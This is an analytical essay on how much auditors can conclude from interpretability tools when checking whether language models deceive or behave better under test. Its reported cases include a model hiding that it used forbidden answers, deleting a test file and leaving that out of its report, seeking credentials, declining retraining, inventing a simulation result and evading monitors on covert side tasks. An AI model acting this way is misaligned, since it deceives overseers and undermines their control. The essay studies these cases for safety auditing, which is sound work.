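Auditors use recall figures, patching results and proofs to support sentences about a model, and some sentences need far more support than others. Suppose the question is whether a model recognises tests and behaves better during them. An auditor might want to make any of five claims:

1. A representation is present. "These activations carry information about whether a prompt is a test."
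2. Changing it changes behaviour on tested inputs. "Weakening this direction makes the model help with misuse more often in these 200 scenarios."
3. A mechanism explains the behaviour. "The model refuses because it believes the prompt is a test."
4. A property holds throughout a stated region. "The model refuses every prompt in this set."
5. The model lacks a dangerous property. "The model has no hidden goal that it pursues when it thinks nobody is watching."

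The claims get stronger in roughly this order, but they don't necessarily build on one another. A verifier can prove that a property holds throughout a region without anyone understanding the mechanism. Explaining more of a model's behaviour doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous property, because the danger could lie in the part that remains unexplained.

| Method | Target | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Strongest claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
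|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in a metric from replacing one activation | Exact for one prompt pair, with a sampling margin for averages | For averages, a random sample of prompt pairs | "This replacement changes this behaviour by this much." | "This component doesn't matter." |
| Attribution patching | The same change | An error bound that depends on curvature | A proved limit on how fast curvature changes along the whole step | "These components are worth patching exactly." | "The low-scoring components have no effect." |
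| ACDC and other circuit searches | A small circuit that reproduces a behaviour | None of practical use from the search, but a statistical bound from testing the finished circuit | Fresh test prompts of the stated kind | "This circuit matches the model this closely on such prompts." | "This is the mechanism." |
| Certified Circuits | Which edges a search keeps | Proof that a few edits to the data can't reverse a decision | Random deletion of prompts | "Changing four prompts would not reverse these decisions." | "This circuit is correct." |
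| Distributed alignment search | Whether a network follows a proposed algorithm | None about the algorithm, though each swap's result is exact | Later layers respond to the direction's normal variation | "These swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts." | "The model runs this algorithm." |
| Formal verification and compact proofs | A formula about outputs on a defined set of inputs | Proof for every input in the set | An exact specification and a small network | "This property holds throughout this region." | "The model is honest." |
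| Probes | Miss and false-alarm rates on a stated distribution | Statistical bound | Independent, correctly labelled test cases | "This probe catches at least this share of such cases." | "It would catch a new kind of deception." |
| Sparse autoencoders | The model's true features | Recovery theorems | Conditions that nobody has shown a language model to meet | "This direction is active on these texts." | "The dictionary has no deception feature, so the model has none." |
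| Descriptions of activations in words | None that researchers agree on | None | Similarity to models with known secrets | "This activation is worth investigating." | "The model was thinking this." |

No method in the table supports the claim that a model lacks a dangerous property, because that claim requires an argument as well as a measurement.

### The argument from absence

The argument usually goes like this:

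1. If the model were deceptive, the tool would show it.
2. The tool shows nothing.
3. So the model is not deceptive.

The logic is valid, but the first premise, taken literally, requires a tool that always detects deception, whatever form it takes. Patching and circuit searches can't support that premise because they start from a behaviour the auditor has already noticed. Formal verification could support it if somebody wrote a specification of deception and the network were small enough. A complete SAE dictionary would help, but the auditor would still have to recognise which of its many thousands of features are behind deception.

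That leaves probes, and whole audit procedures, whose miss rates researchers have measured on models with known secrets. These support only a weaker premise, that the tool would *probably* show deception. The conclusion then becomes a probability too. The earlier formula for a clean result is simpler in terms of odds, and it can also include false alarms:

odds after a clean result = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

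The fraction on the right is a likelihood ratio. It compares how often deceptive models get a clean result with how often honest ones do.

In the earlier case of a 10% chance of deception and no false alarms, the miss rate the auditor needs depends on how low that chance has to go. The last column shows how many independent deceptive test models the tool would have to catch, without missing any, to establish that miss rate with 95% confidence.

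| Chance of deception after a clean result | Highest acceptable miss rate | Test models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 5 |
| 1% | 9.1% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 332 |

*AuditBench* has 56 models, which is enough for the 1% row if the models count as independent, but far too few for the 0.1% row. All the figures also depend on the planted models resembling the deceptive models an auditor might meet.

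Anthropic has tested its own audits in this way, though on a small scale. Its February 2026 risk report describes four exercises with deliberately misaligned models. In one, the 2025 contest, human teams uncovered a single model's hidden objective. In another, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that system prompts had created. Audits also identified all four models trained to be subtly misaligned and all three trained to sabotage the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, reports that an audit missed a model the company had trained to put bugs in code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file.

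Pooling these very different exercises gives 15 successes in 19 attempts, a miss rate of 21% with a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. If this were the true rate, and honest models always passed, a clean audit would lower a 10% chance of deception to about 2%, which is a real improvement but still above 1%. The estimate is also crude. The audits relied heavily on behaviour, so we can infer little from it about the interpretability tools alone, and most of the models were much weaker than current ones. Honest models might not always pass either, because a brief manual review in one exercise found worrying behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models.

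The premise that the tool shows nothing also depends on how its output was filtered. When Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model released only to selected partners, it flagged a transcript if an SAE feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a calibration set. A threshold like that will flag some transcripts from any model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the team removed groups where the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading a text about deception. "The tool shows nothing" would therefore mean that nothing worrying was left after this filtering, which can itself miss worrying transcripts.

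### Why several tools can be little better than one

An imperfect tool can still provide useful evidence about whether a model is deceptive. Suppose the chance of deception is 5% before the audit, and a tool flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. A flag is 16 times as likely from a deceptive model as from an honest one, so it raises the chance of deception from 5% to 46%. A clean result is only 0.21 times as likely from a deceptive model as from an honest one (0.20/0.95), so it lowers the chance to 1.1%. Neither result is conclusive, but either could justify changing what to investigate next.

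Suppose the auditor uses three such tools and all three give clean results. If the tools' errors are independent, the auditor can multiply the three likelihood ratios, and the chance of deception falls to about 0.05%.

But the tools may share a flaw. Perhaps their developers built all of them from examples of models that lied because a prompt told them to, and 15% of deceptive models lie in a way none of the tools can detect. Each tool still misses 20% of deceptive models overall, so its individual test results look the same as before. But about 15% of deceptive models now get past all three, so three clean results lower the chance of deception only to 0.9%, and the second and third tools add almost nothing.

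Researchers have to run all the tools on the same deceptive models and count how often every tool fails on the same model, because separate miss rates don't show whether the failures overlap.

### What Anthropic inferred from activations

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it uses interpretability before releasing a model. In February 2026 it described SAE features, attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another) and "activation oracles" as practical tools for alignment investigations. The oracles, which Anthropic later renamed activation verbalizers, are language models that turn an activation into a short text description.

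Most of the resulting claims are about presence. In one episode, Mythos Preview was not supposed to read database records that contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search revealed the answer, and the model submitted it without saying so, widening its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Features associated with cheating and strategic manipulation were active during the cover-up but not when the model wrote the original search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an honest mistake. The inference about the cover-up is fairly safe, but mainly because the model had already discussed in its written reasoning how to avoid looking suspicious. The inference about the search depends on features not being active, and the SAE may lack the relevant feature.

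Readouts are more valuable when the model's text reveals nothing. Anthropic applied the verbalizer to Mythos Preview's turns in simulated audits, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. About 7.6% of turns showed signs that the model recognised an evaluation, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. As a control, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions and found such signs in only seven. This difference makes it unlikely that the verbalizer mentions tests at random. It doesn't prove that the verbalizer is accurate, because the audits contained far more dramatic situations, which the verbalizer might associate with tests whatever the model represents. Anthropic acknowledges that false positives could be more common in high-stakes deployment.

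The tools can also give conflicting results. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files, and didn't mention the deletion in its final report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on roughly 10% of tokens, but the team found no SAE feature for grader awareness. The team trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the feature. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported that SAEs had again failed to measure grader awareness. This time, linear probes gave higher scores on the transcripts the verbalizer had flagged, which makes it more likely that the SAEs had missed something real. An auditor who relied on the SAEs alone would have reported no sign of grader awareness.

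Anthropic compared three measures of evaluation awareness in the same model: probes, verbalizer descriptions, and the model's own rating when asked afterwards whether a conversation had been a test. All three distinguished audits from real use, but the correlations between them were small. Anthropic leaves open whether they capture different kinds of awareness or are just noisy. If two measures are noisy versions of the same quantity, with independent errors, the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with that quantity. A correlation of 0.25 would then mean that at least one measure correlates with the quantity at no more than 0.5.

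Anthropic is most cautious about alarming readouts that no other evidence supports. When Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to retraining in a simulated ritual, the verbalizer described the model as "weighing sabotage". The company warns against treating this as the model's real attitude, because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining and the description may simply reflect that topic. That caution seems right, but it would be just as reasonable to doubt a reassuring description, so a safety case has to apply the same standard to both.

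### Causal checks

Anthropic supports claims about influence by steering its models and measuring how their behaviour changes. The best example concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user didn't ask to delete. The team cut real coding transcripts off just before such an action and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue them many times. Adding directions for calm emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while directions for frustration or caution had the opposite effect. In unaltered transcripts, calm directions also tended to be more active before destructive actions. Together, these results support the claim that the directions influence behaviour in such transcripts. Anthropic suspects the reason is that positive emotions push the model to act straight away, but that explanation goes further than the claim about influence.

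Another experiment shows why a feature's description is a poor guide to its effects. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Weakening the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model refused to continue. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. Someone who saw only that the feature was active during the search might have expected strengthening it to increase the searching.

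The checks on evaluation awareness are weaker. If a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, suppressing that recognition should reveal worse behaviour. In Mythos Preview, suppressing three directions related to evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on deception or power-seeking. For comparison, the team also suppressed directions unrelated to evaluation awareness, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

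When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Mythos 5 with a much weaker intervention, only one of the three directions clearly reduced talk of being in a test and increased misaligned behaviour. The effects of another were no larger than the noise in the controls. Some irrelevant directions changed misaligned behaviour about as much as the successful one did, so part of the successful direction's effect may come merely from disturbing the model. The probes that measured evaluation awareness used the same three directions. If a direction partly represents something else, such as a friendly conversation, the error affects both the measurement and the causal check.

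Evidence that something influences a model's behavior may not establish the mechanism, and grader awareness is a clear example. In coding tasks from training, suppressing grader awareness reduced several presentation habits, such as announcing that the model had followed instructions, and also lowered the model's reward. But rewriting the prompts to look more like real use reduced the same habits while lowering grader awareness only modestly. Grader awareness therefore influences these habits, but something else does too.

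Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relies on descriptions of activations and reports no steering in its white-box section. An AI investigator read transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model, and looked for differences between the descriptions and what the model wrote. It found cases where the model seemed to represent results internally as invented, for instance when it wrote that it had run a simulation it had never run. Anthropic says the findings match those from earlier models and don't indicate significant misalignment. Because the transcripts weren't a random sample, the method can reveal kinds of problems but not how common they are.

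### How much weight the conclusions gave this evidence

Anthropic has mostly used interpretability as supporting evidence. In the February risk report, it judged it "likely, though not certain" that several person-weeks of investigation into Claude Opus 4.6 would have caught misaligned goals active in many contexts. It did not expect the investigation to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the team hadn't studied. This is an unusually direct statement of how far the absence argument's first premise holds, but it rests on judgment rather than a measured miss rate.

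In the April risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic takes some further reassurance from "limited" work on the internals of recent models. To address the possibility that the model behaves well only in tests, the company relies mainly on monitored internal use on real tasks, and secondarily on suppressing evaluation awareness. It admits that it has no direct evidence that suppression would reliably reveal hidden misalignment, and it didn't use the technique in its most realistic audits.

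The company set out its reasoning more formally in its August risk report. According to a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. Many later steps use the absence argument: the company has seen no evidence of severe hidden misalignment, the models couldn't hide it well, so it probably isn't there. Limits on what models can do secretly thus support the opening premise, and interpretability has a smaller role.

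This support may be weakening. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing harmful side tasks without alerting a monitor. In one set of tests, the model succeeded about 25% of the time when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning and 16% to 17% when the monitor could. Most attempts failed even though the company had searched for prompts that made the model as stealthy as possible. But as models get better at hiding, the premise will have to rest more on tools that can detect what they hide, and those tools will need known miss rates.

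Behavioural evidence changed the overall rating. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the Fable 5 summary to describe alignment risk as "very low". By September, the assessment was "low rather than very low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Other developers have publicly used interpretability for narrower purposes. Google has put probes into Gemini to detect misuse, which requires only that the probes predict misuse accurately. OpenAI has relied more on monitoring models' written reasoning. Its researchers have also used SAEs to find a direction in GPT-4o linked to misaligned behaviour, and steering along it changed how misaligned the model was. Neither company's use of interpretability requires claiming that a model has no hidden goals.

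### Safety-case methods and the EU AI Act

A safety case has to state how each piece of evidence supports its claim. Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for critical systems such as aircraft software, is particularly strict about this. It separates a measurement from the useful conclusion drawn from it, and requires a justification for the step between them. For example, an auditor might find that descriptions of a model's activations mention graders on 10% of tokens. To conclude that the model is reasoning about its grader, the auditor also needs a reason to believe the descriptions.

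Assurance 2.0 also requires the people writing a safety case to look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine the argument. One example is that the verbalizer may be inventing what it reports, a doubt that Anthropic's probes partly answer. Another is that the SAE may have no feature for what the audit is looking for. This doubt applies to almost every clean SAE result, and nobody has a general answer to it. The case is complete only when no remaining doubt could reasonably change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

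An interpretability result can matter more in some parts of a safety case than in others. Anthropic separates the risk that a model attempts something harmful from the risk that the attempt succeeds. Evidence about hidden goals bears on the risk of an attempt. The case can tolerate a fairly high miss rate from the tools that look for such goals if sandboxes and monitors make success very unlikely, but not if the model has broad access and little supervision.

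The EU AI Act is less demanding about the argument. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must prepare technical documentation covering the system's general logic, its key design choices, and the tests and metrics that support claims about its accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't require anyone to study the model's activations. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

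Measured error rates fit in the testing section of the documentation. A provider could report a probe's miss rate together with the threshold, the number of independent cases and the source of the labels. Using a circuit to describe the general logic is riskier, because Mahale's equally defensible analyses of one small model often disagreed. A narrower statement would be safer, giving the prompts, the metric, the replacement activations and how closely the circuit matched the model on fresh examples.

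Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including evaluating and adversarially testing their models and documenting the results. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for these duties and for California's frontier AI law. A developer can meet such duties without claiming to have proved that a model has no hidden goals.

### Do auditors need guarantees first?

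Joshi and colleagues, among others, want researchers to define an identifiable target before anyone relies on interpretability in a safety-critical decision. Anthropic's three measures of evaluation awareness are good evidence for this view. When the measures disagreed, the company couldn't tell whether they captured different things or were inaccurate. More data of the same kind won't settle that, because nobody has defined evaluation awareness independently of the measures. The problem is worse for rare, severe failures. Engineers can correct a spam filter after it makes mistakes, but a developer may not get to learn from the first time a dangerous model passes an audit. Methods with a good record on weaker models may also fail on the first model that can hide its goals.

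Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that no current approach, whether it examines a model's internals or only its behaviour, is likely to detect deception in very capable systems with high reliability. If he is right, a developer who rejects interpretability because it lacks guarantees is left with other methods that also lack them. Nanda would use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards and judge it by whether it improves results on tasks where researchers can measure success.

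An audit that waits for a theorem about a feature before using it can miss real problems. During Mythos Preview's training, a feature labeled "guilt" drew attention to an episode in which the model had emptied files it was supposed to delete. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting them. Anyone can confirm that the tool was missing by looking at the training environment, whether or not "guilt" is the right name for the feature.

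I think the pragmatic view is right about searching for problems. A false lead wastes some investigation time, and other evidence can confirm a true one, so the tool only has to find enough problems to be worth the effort. A developer who wants to cite a clean result as a reason to release a model needs a known miss rate, or a proof about the property itself. The critics are right that usefulness isn't enough here, but identifiable features wouldn't be enough either, because two analysts could recover the same features and both fail to recognise the one involved in deception.

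Using many safeguards doesn't remove this requirement, because they may all miss the same model. In one case, though, the model with the memory file got past the alignment audit, but Anthropic's monitoring of models in use caught its sabotage, and the tools that monitor training flagged the data used to create it. A single case can't show how often one safeguard catches what another misses, so developers who rely on layers of protection would learn more from running every layer on the same set of misaligned models than from improving each layer's separate score.
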